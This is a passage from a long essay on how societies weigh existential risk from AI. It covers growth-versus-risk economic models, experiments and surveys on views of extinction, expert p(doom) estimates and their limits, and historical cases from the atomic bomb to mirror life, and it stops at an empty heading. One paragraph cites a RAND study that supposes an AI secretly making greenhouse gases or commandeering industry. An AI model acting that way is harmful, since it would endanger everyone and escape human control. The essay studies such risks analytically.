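The models use a single representative agent to stand for everyone, so they mostly cannot show which groups gain from AI and which only share the danger. Jones notes, however, that poor people should be more willing to accept risk for growth. With a γ of 2 and a 1 per cent risk for each year of use, someone with half the average American consumption would want to run the AI for about eleven years, while someone with twice the average would never turn it on. A government that follows the average person's preference will therefore expose the rich to more risk than they want and deny the poor some of the growth they would choose.

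This assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. Suppose AI raises average consumption by 57 per cent, but half the population consumes 2.5 times as much as before and the other half, having lost their jobs, only 0.64 times as much. The average score on Jones's scale rises from 6 to 6.02, compared with 6.36 if everyone had gained 57 per cent. The equal gain would justify a one-time extinction risk of up to 5.7 per cent, but the unequal one only about 0.3 per cent. How a country shares the benefits of AI therefore affects how much existential risk it should accept to get them. This gives the finance ministry and the officials who worry about superintelligence a reason to talk to each other, even if unemployment never leads to catastrophe.

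The models also leave out who would pay for safety. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones, looks at what governments have paid to reduce another extinction risk. By a generous estimate, the United States has spent about $3 billion finding and deflecting asteroids. She guesses that this halved the chance of an impact that would devastate the country, a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. On that guess, the spending saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's method would allow $7.5 million per life, so by that standard the country should have spent far more.

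Perhaps people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths, or find tiny probabilities hard to grasp. Chevalier also suspects free-riding. Someone who stays at home in a pandemic mainly protects herself and her family, and a government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first. A country that deflects an asteroid protects everybody, including countries that paid nothing, and hardly any outside the United States and Europe have paid.

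Suppose a programme costs $50 billion and reduces the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. At $10 million a life, it is worth $34 billion to the United States, so Americans will not pay for it alone. Even if the average life worldwide is valued at only $2 million, the programme is worth $160 billion to the world, more than three times its cost. Each country could therefore sensibly refuse to fund it alone, even though all countries together should fund it.

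AI makes this problem worse than an asteroid would, because people can profit from developing AI. If rich countries hold AI back at their own expense, poorer ones with more to gain from growth may speed it up, and Chevalier warns that some could do so for strategic advantage. Companies face the same problem, which Jones described to the Stanford writer Gilson (2026) as a prisoner's dilemma in which each laboratory expects the race to go on without it and thinks it may be safer than its rivals.

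People may also be too impatient to pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the risk of extinction makes people discount the future more heavily. Parents can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but not if the same event would kill the children too. If people discount the future by 2 per cent a year, and then add a 1 per cent annual chance of extinction, the value of a permanent benefit falls from 50 years' worth to 33. So the greater the threat, the less reason they have to invest in anything long-term, including their own survival. The effect is strongest when the danger is permanent, as in Thorstad's model. If people face the danger only once and are safe afterwards, as Jones assumes, a high risk is a good reason to spend on reducing it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the same two economists, finds that even a low probability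 of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety.

Jones suggests taxing the specialized chips that AI runs on and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would have to apply in China as well as in the United States, or laboratories would have a reason to move their computing to wherever chips were untaxed.

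## Experiments and surveys on how people weigh extinction

A government that adopted Jones's chip tax would need voters to accept it, and voters may not weigh extinction the way the planner in his model does. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on how voters weigh it. Other researchers have asked AI experts how likely a catastrophe is. The experts' answers are used in models like Jones's and in the public argument about "p(doom)", informal shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

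### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

Parfit predicted that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and a war that kills nearly everyone than between that war and extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The psychology of existential risk*, with 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and Oxford's student body. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those participants then chose which was worse, the step from nobody dying to 80 per cent dying or the step from 80 per cent to everyone. The researchers described people who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

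The researchers replaced Parfit's 99 per cent with 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible. This should also have made his view easier to accept, since the first step now involves 4 times as many deaths as the last, instead of 99 times. Even so, only 23 per cent of the British participants and 19 per cent of the Americans thought the last step was worse.

The researchers randomly assigned other participants to altered versions. One was about zebras instead of people. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and a fourth described that future as a utopia with no war, crime or sadness. The researchers also gave two of the versions to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely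 bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and tend to overlook the long-term consequences. The reminder's effect supports this, since it contained no argument and still roughly doubled the share. The utopian version is harder to interpret because it not only made the future better but also stated that humanity recovers, while the reminder said only that recovery was possible. Some people who saw the unaltered version may have cared a great deal about the long future but doubted that the survivors would rebuild. The experiment cannot distinguish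 them from people who never thought about the future.

In the sterility version nobody dies early, as in Parfit's case of people who live for a thousand years and have no children. About half of the British participants and seven in ten Americans still thought the last step was the smaller one. This judgment is closer to a person-affecting view than to total utilitarianism, although sterility also harms living people who want children. In the American sample, the difference between this version and the unaltered one could be due to chance.

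The last column may explain why warnings about extinction so often fail to persuade. Most people who work on existential risk find extinction uniquely bad without prompting, unlike most of their audience. However, the 86 per cent is based on only 28 answers.

### How likely it would have to be to come first

Someone can think extinction would be terrible and still consider it too unlikely to spend much on. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China how likely extinction from any cause was within about a century. The median answers were 5 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Participants also said how likely extinction would have to be to become the very highest priority of governments and society, with median answers of 30 per cent in the United States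 and 40 per cent in China. About 71 per cent of the American and 64 per cent of the Chinese participants required a higher probability than they had estimated. The differences between the two countries were not statistically significant.

Coleman and colleagues call the required probabilities "remarkably high", and by Bostrom's reasoning they are absurd. They look more sensible if we count only people now alive. A 5 per cent chance of losing 8 billion people over a century comes to 400 million expected deaths, or 4 million a year. That is about three times the number who die on the world's roads, but far fewer than die of disease. When 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, close to where it would rank by expected deaths. It was ahead of transport and car crashes but behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

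People were split over where to rank extinction, which the average does not show. Their rankings varied more than they would have if the answers had been spread evenly over all eight places. That can only happen when many people put extinction near the top and many others put it near the bottom, so a politician would not find a typical voter's view of it.

The wording of the question also matters greatly. In the first American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority" when the statement named no alternatives. The median participant thought 11 per cent of the world's income should go to reducing that risk, and believed 2 per cent already did. These answers show goodwill, but participants did not have to weigh this spending against other uses of the money, such as hospitals.

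Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. This comparison, which made the larger stakes of extinction easier to see, cut the median probability at which people said extinction should become the top priority from 20 to 9.5 per cent. But it did not significantly change how they divided resources between extinction and five other issues.

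Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be "relatively fixed", but the experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The share of people who required more than their own estimate fell from 75 to 63 per cent, so only about one person in eight changed sides. If each of them had moved one point towards extinction on the seven-point scale, the average would have risen by about 0.12. It rose by 0.10, which is too small for a sample this size to distinguish from zero.

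In another experiment, some of the 568 American participants first spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences. The training didn't change their priorities or the required probability, which stayed at about 20 per cent, but it lowered their median estimate of the risk itself from 12 to 5 per cent. The trained group was therefore less likely than the untrained one to think extinction deserved first place. Perhaps people give lower estimates when they think carefully about probability, but their beliefs about the risk are not settled if such brief training can more than halve the median estimate.

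SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, in which 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. This is hard to reconcile with the median of 5 per cent that Coleman and colleagues found for extinction from all causes. They collected their answers between 2022 and 2024, and opinion may have shifted since. But they asked for a number, while the pollsters offered phrases such as "somewhat likely", which people can interpret very differently. The same blog notes that 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

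### Whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms

Some critics fear that stories about extinction make people care less about the harm AI already does, a complaint made in the *Nature* editorial that Price answered. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential dangers, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times.

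The existential headlines made participants rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms.

One result points the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Taken alone, this would be good evidence of distraction. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses over the three experiments, and among so many tests a few will look impressive by luck. After they corrected for this, the P value was 0.051, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. (A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the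 headlines had no effect.)

The third experiment gives a better reason to dismiss the result than its missing the limit by a thousandth, which would be a poor one. Among the third experiment's 4,800 participants, the same rating went up by 0.11, a change that could easily be chance. The earlier drop was most likely a fluke, although a small distraction effect remains possible. Narayanan has publicly admitted that he was wrong about the distraction argument, and says he had changed his mind well before the paper came out.

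These are only expressed attitudes, and someone filling in a questionnaire can worry more about everything at once, while a minister with a fixed budget cannot spend more on everything. Coleman's participants also ranked extinction much lower when they had to weigh it against healthcare, so a better test of distraction would force people to choose. Reading five headlines also cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

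Participants considered existential risks less likely than immediate harms, but rated the impact of the two as roughly equal if they did happen. Perhaps people use the top of any scale for anything very bad. They may also be thinking about the victims and forgetting about the future, as Schubert and his colleagues found.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied economic worries instead. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. In the control group, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition about it. People already cared about the economic side of AI without politicians having to persuade them.

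The other participants read a statement by a fictitious politician. A pessimistic statement, about lost jobs and worse working conditions, raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. An optimistic one, about productivity and new jobs, lowered it by 2.6 points, and a balanced one raised it by 4 points. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign a petition by 3 to 3.5 points, and the pessimistic one had no significant effect on it. Only about 3 per cent of the whole sample signed anything. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

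Battiston and colleagues' paper has not been peer reviewed. None of its statements mentioned extinction, so it cannot show whether fear for jobs or fear for humanity moves voters more. But it suggests that a single message about AI has little lasting effect, which is another reason to doubt that a few alarming headlines could distract the public for long.

### What AI researchers and forecasters expect

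The best-known numbers come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In its main question, researchers are asked for the probability that future advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This combines two of the endpoints that Sienicki and Sienicki keep separate, so the answers don't show how much of the risk is extinction.

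AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the group invited researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published in six leading venues, and kept 1,580 of the 2,052 responses. The median estimate was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. The researchers answered in December 2024, before the incidents of 2026. Staff of frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the six venues.

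The median doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few of them change their answers. In the latest survey, 51 per cent of the researchers gave an answer of at least 10 per cent across three versions of the question. In 2023 the share was already between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording. Concern has probably grown a little, but the survey doesn't show that the typical researcher became twice as worried.

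Nine in ten invitations to the 2023 AI Impacts survey went unanswered, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds to this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She points out that the invitation did not mention risk, and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Her best evidence comes from researchers who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of very advanced AI. Their median was 5 per cent, the same as everyone else's, so activists were not responsible for the result. But agreement from researchers who had barely considered the subject gives little reason to trust the figure.

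The researchers' answers show other signs of guessing. In the 2024 survey, they gave a median date of 2042 for an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no consistent forecast, though differences in the definitions may explain some of it.

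In the survey behind Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use and 7 per cent for jobs. The two surveys are compatible, because researchers can accept that an existential catastrophe is possible and still worry more about other things.

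Figures from individual researchers are even harder to compare. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent, with no date attached. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, but only if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is for a decade. Because the periods and conditions differ, an average of the three would not be meaningful. Researchers who speak publicly are also a selected group. Irving's figure comes from interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts and that members of safety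 teams are overrepresented.

Who is surveyed can have a very large effect on the estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before the talks began. The question was close to the one AI Impacts asked, but added the condition that AI development goes ahead "unimpeded".

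Agreement can also be misleading. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The median was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models had probably learned the published poll results from their training data. People read the polls too, so a thousand researchers who answer 5 or 10 per cent have not made a thousand independent judgements.

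### Forecasts that separate the assumptions

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks narrower questions of a regular panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events over shorter periods. In the May and June 2026 survey wave, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, FRI asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years. Humanity could recover from most such events, so this is a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. The panel answered separately for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by then.

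| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Asking separately how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it would be shows where experts disagree. Two experts who give estimates of 2 and 10 per cent may agree about the danger and differ only about the timing. Disagreement about timing is much easier to resolve, because new evidence about the pace of progress appears every few months.

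Extinction would meet the FRI's test, but so would many disasters that leave billions of survivors, so the panel's chance of extinction must be lower than these figures. But the question leaves out permanent disempowerment without mass death, which the AI Impacts question includes. The survey's closest forecast to that danger is about authoritarian government. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of eight large democracies, among them the United States, Germany and India, would become authoritarian by 2040. Even that would be far from permanent disempowerment, since dictatorships can fall.

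*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "catastrophic" for events much smaller than extinction. It reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts judged 24 risks over several rounds. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. With business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks a better than 10 per cent chance of reaching that level by 2030. Even with practical countermeasures, five stayed above 10 per cent, including inequality and unemployment, the concentration of power, and weapons and cyberattacks.

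A loss of 100 billion dollars is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. A reader who saw only "experts" and "catastrophic" in a headline could easily confuse the 10 per cent in this study with the 10 per cent in the AI Impacts survey, though the two figures refer to very different events. Still, the experts readily treated unemployment and dangerous weapons as parts of one problem, roughly as Kulveit and colleagues recommend.

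### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they accept that evidence of an existential risk may come too late to be useful, so some speculation is unavoidable. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, and that governments do not worry much about extinction by alien invaders, though nobody can rule that out.

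The objection is serious because forecasters have no earlier superintelligences to study and no theory that predicts how one would behave. A good record at forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting superintelligence. AI Impacts' surveys have produced answers 56 years apart to two similar questions, so basing a policy on the difference between estimates of 5 and 10 per cent would be foolish.

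The essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid* in the Breakthrough Journal argues that extinction is the wrong thing to estimate. Its example is a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, tried to rule out ways AI might kill everyone. RAND ruled out nuclear war as a cause of extinction because there are too few usable warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. It did not rule out an AI that secretly manufactures powerful greenhouse gases. The essay argues that an AI able to commandeer that much industry could also build more warheads, and concludes that a nuclear holocaust is reason enough to act, whether or not anyone survives.

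That is good advice about nuclear weapons, because a government doesn't need to know whether a nuclear war would kill everyone to want AI kept away from missile launches. But planning for catastrophe instead of extinction still requires guesses, like those the FRI's panel made when asked about catastrophes. The advice also doesn't help with a permanent loss of control that kills few people, because there may be no smaller disaster to plan for.

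Grace replies to the critics that "there is not an alternative to making guesses about the future." A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already guessing at the size of the benefits and harms, and it acts as though it had a probability in mind even if it refuses to name one. Governments ignore the risk of an alien invasion, for example, because they have estimated, if only informally, that it is extremely unlikely.

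Grace does not claim her surveys produce reliable forecasts, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Rough estimates can be enough for some decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe of the kind the FRI describes would cost the world 1,000 trillion dollars. A system of outside audits would cost 100 billion dollars and remove a tenth of the risk. It would be worth having if the risk were above 0.1 per cent, because 0.1 per cent of a tenth of 1,000 trillion is 100 billion. A long ban on more capable models would cost 20 trillion dollars in lost output and remove half the risk. It would be worth having only if the risk were above 4 per cent.

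The panel's median estimate of the risk for the rest of the century is 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress. The audits are worth their cost at either figure. An official who rejected them as too expensive would be claiming that the risk is below 0.1 per cent, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports that number no more than any other. More expensive measures need better evidence. The ban is justified at 10 per cent but not at 2, so the critics are right that the estimates cannot settle whether to adopt it.

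Officials can also avoid the dispute by choosing measures that are worthwhile for other reasons, such as better defences against cyberattacks. This is much of the appeal of the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The approach does not work for measures that make sense only if the existential risk is real, which may include a ban.

Agreement on the size of the risk would not settle what to do about it. AI Impacts asked the researchers in its 2024 survey which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. A faster pace and a slower pace were each chosen by 34 per cent, and 29 per cent preferred the current pace. The researchers agreed much more about safety research, which 72 per cent wanted expanded. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly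 half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Yet almost two-thirds thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

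## Past technologies treated as threats to humanity

Officials who distrust surveys about AI can look instead at how people handled earlier technologies they feared. Since 1942, scientists have warned that at least five technologies could harm people everywhere, though only some of the warnings were about extinction. The important facts in each case are who gave the warning, how good the evidence was, what people would have given up by holding back, and whether anyone could check that others were holding back too.

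### Whether the first bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was helping to design the atomic bomb, suggested that its heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. Each fusion would release more heat, so the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he raised this worry with other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Bethe soon decided it could not happen. Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, took longer to reassure. The novelist Pearl Buck, who later interviewed him, wrote that Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million.

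The physicists compared the rate at which very hot air gains energy from fusing nuclei with the rate at which it loses energy as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a very high rate. The losses were still larger at every temperature. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in August 1946. According to their abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, no bomb then under consideration could even produce the most dangerous temperatures. A bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius, which would take more than a thousand tonnes of bomb fuel. The bomb that exploded in New Mexico in July 1945 contained about six kilograms.

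At the worst temperature, energy losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, and the three physicists asked for further work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. A much better calculation in 1979 confirmed their conclusion and ruled out ignition of the air or the oceans. But bomb designers got other calculations badly wrong, as in 1954, when the Castle Bravo test released 15 megatons, about two and a half times what they expected, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. If a calculation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error that bad, it cannot by itself show that a risk is below three in a million.

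Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Stopping work would have meant giving up the bomb in the middle of a world war. A halt would have been easy to verify, because one project controlled the only bomb the physicists could have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner who studied the episode, found no evidence that they consulted civilian officials about the risk, so a few scientists decided for everyone alive.

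Compton's limit of a three in a million chance of killing everyone is stricter than it needs to be if only living people count. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance amounts to 6,900 expected deaths, roughly a quarter of the number the Second World War killed on an average day. If future lives also count, the expected loss is 30 billion lives on Bostrom's lowest estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives.

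### Nuclear weapons from 1946 to 1968

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

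The evidence in 1946 did not show that humanity's survival was at stake, since the United States had only a handful of atomic bombs and nobody else had any. Uranium mines and enrichment plants are large and hard to hide, so inspection could have worked, but only if Stalin had opened the closed Soviet Union to foreign inspectors. Each side would also have had to trust its survival to a system that its main rival might sabotage.

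*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (European Journal of International Relations, 2026) uses the history of nuclear weapons to explain how dangerous technologies become permanent. According to the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, many scientists and politicians wanted international control, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies and alliances depended on the bomb. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before people know enough about it to agree that it needs controlling.

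Hydrogen bombs made warnings of nuclear war more credible because they could be a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto signed by ten scientists, including Albert Einstein, who had signed it shortly before his death. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, but acknowledged that nobody knew how far the deadly fallout would spread. The signatories asked governments to renounce war. No government did, though the manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control.

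Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate about disarmament. The others promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections of their nuclear material in return for help with civilian nuclear power. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today. But the treaty suited the United States and the Soviet Union, which wanted few rivals, and many of the countries that gave up the option had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. The world's stock of warheads kept growing, from about 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

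The second half of the article's argument concerns why nuclear weapons still exist. People think that nuclear deterrence makes major wars rarer, but that a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. If, for illustration, deterrence had a 0.5 per cent chance of failing each year, a president who served for eight years would face a risk of about 4 per cent, but the risk over 200 years would be 63 per cent. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves most of the danger to later ones. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. This closely resembles the low ranking Coleman's participants gave to extinction.

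Psychology may also help explain why states fail to address threats to humanity. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that the routines of deterrence give nuclear states a stable sense of who they are, which makes them unwilling to disarm. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that policy makers tend to "eternalize" nuclear weapons and climate change, treating them as permanent.

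### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues objected that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had pioneered the technique, asked biologists everywhere to stop the riskiest kinds of experiment until they could meet.

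About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions that became stricter as the risk increased, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They postponed only the most dangerous experiments.

The evidence that recombinant DNA research was dangerous was almost entirely theoretical, and people feared epidemics, not extinction. Restraint delayed some experiments by about seven months and added to laboratory expenses afterwards. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research in the United States, made safety rules a condition of its grants in 1976. Private companies were free to ignore the rules, though most said they would comply. As years of experiments revealed no serious harm, the institutes relaxed the rules, and in 1982 American regulators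 approved insulin from modified bacteria.

Asilomar is therefore a success for voluntary restraint but a poor test of it, because the rules may have prevented very little if the danger was never large. The organizers also left biological weapons off the agenda, which removed the question governments were least likely to agree on.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station was thinning sharply every spring. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.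 Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs were causing the thinning, but strong evidence arrived within months. Later amendments banned the gases almost completely.

The Montreal Protocol easily passed an ordinary cost-benefit test. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring more than $1 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, mostly because fewer people would die of skin cancer. The United States therefore had reason to act without waiting for others, which removed the free-riding problem that Chevalier described with asteroids. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to make substitutes, so a worldwide ban would hurt its business much less than an American one. The protocol also limited trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries to switch.

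Cheating was unusually easy to detect because the gases accumulate in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that levels of one banned CFC were falling more slowly than expected. They traced much of the excess to new emissions from eastern China, and those emissions fell again soon afterwards. The ozone layer is now recovering, and should return to its 1980 state over Antarctica in about forty years.

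Governments mostly treated ozone depletion as a health and environmental problem. The danger may have been greater than they knew. In a 2009 simulation of a world that had kept increasing its use of CFCs, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. But governments could decide that replacing some chemicals in refrigerators was worthwhile without believing that humanity was in danger.

### Mirror life

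Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that normally kill bacteria depend largely on the shape of molecules, so they might not work against it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, which describes the 299-page technical report behind the warning, several of the scientists had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of the four main researchers on an American government grant to work towards a mirror cell. The scientists thought the technology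 was at least a decade away. The RAND Corporation's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates ten to thirty years.

The evidence comes from experiments on mirror molecules and from general biology, because no mirror organism exists. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could digest, though the scientists think a sturdy one could cope. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers have also pointed out that the reversed molecules that would hide the bacterium from the immune system might make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. So a pandemic that destroys much of life on Earth is possible but far from certain.

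Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* reported in May 2026 that the scientists' pause had held, and listed five conditions that made this possible:

- Researchers in the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm.
- Nobody had invested commercially in the dangerous capability.
- The field was small enough to coordinate.
- No government had made winning a race to build it a matter of national standing.
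- The pioneers were willing to abandon their own work.

Scientists have also given up little by not creating mirror life, because they can still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs that the body breaks down slowly. Proving that nobody will go on to make a mirror organism is harder. Suppliers could screen orders for unusual ingredients, but the same ingredients have legitimate uses, and a small laboratory would be easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that prevention is proving harder than the near-agreement among experts would suggest.

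RAND published a strategy for the American government in July 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarizes its argument that prevention has to come first because containment might become impossible once the first experiment succeeds. The strategy recommends working openly with China from the start, since secrecy or an agreement among allies alone could provoke the race it was meant to prevent. In September, specialists met in Singapore to discuss regulation. So far the main achievement is still voluntary restraint by scientists. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some of them are pushing for bans or heavy restrictions.

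The pause on work toward mirror bacteria is the closest anyone has come to the approach Bostrom recommended in 2002, acting on foresight before any disaster occurs. But the pause is two years old, and no one can yet build a mirror bacterium. Whether it will hold will be clearer when a laboratory could build one within a year or two.

### The American automation debate

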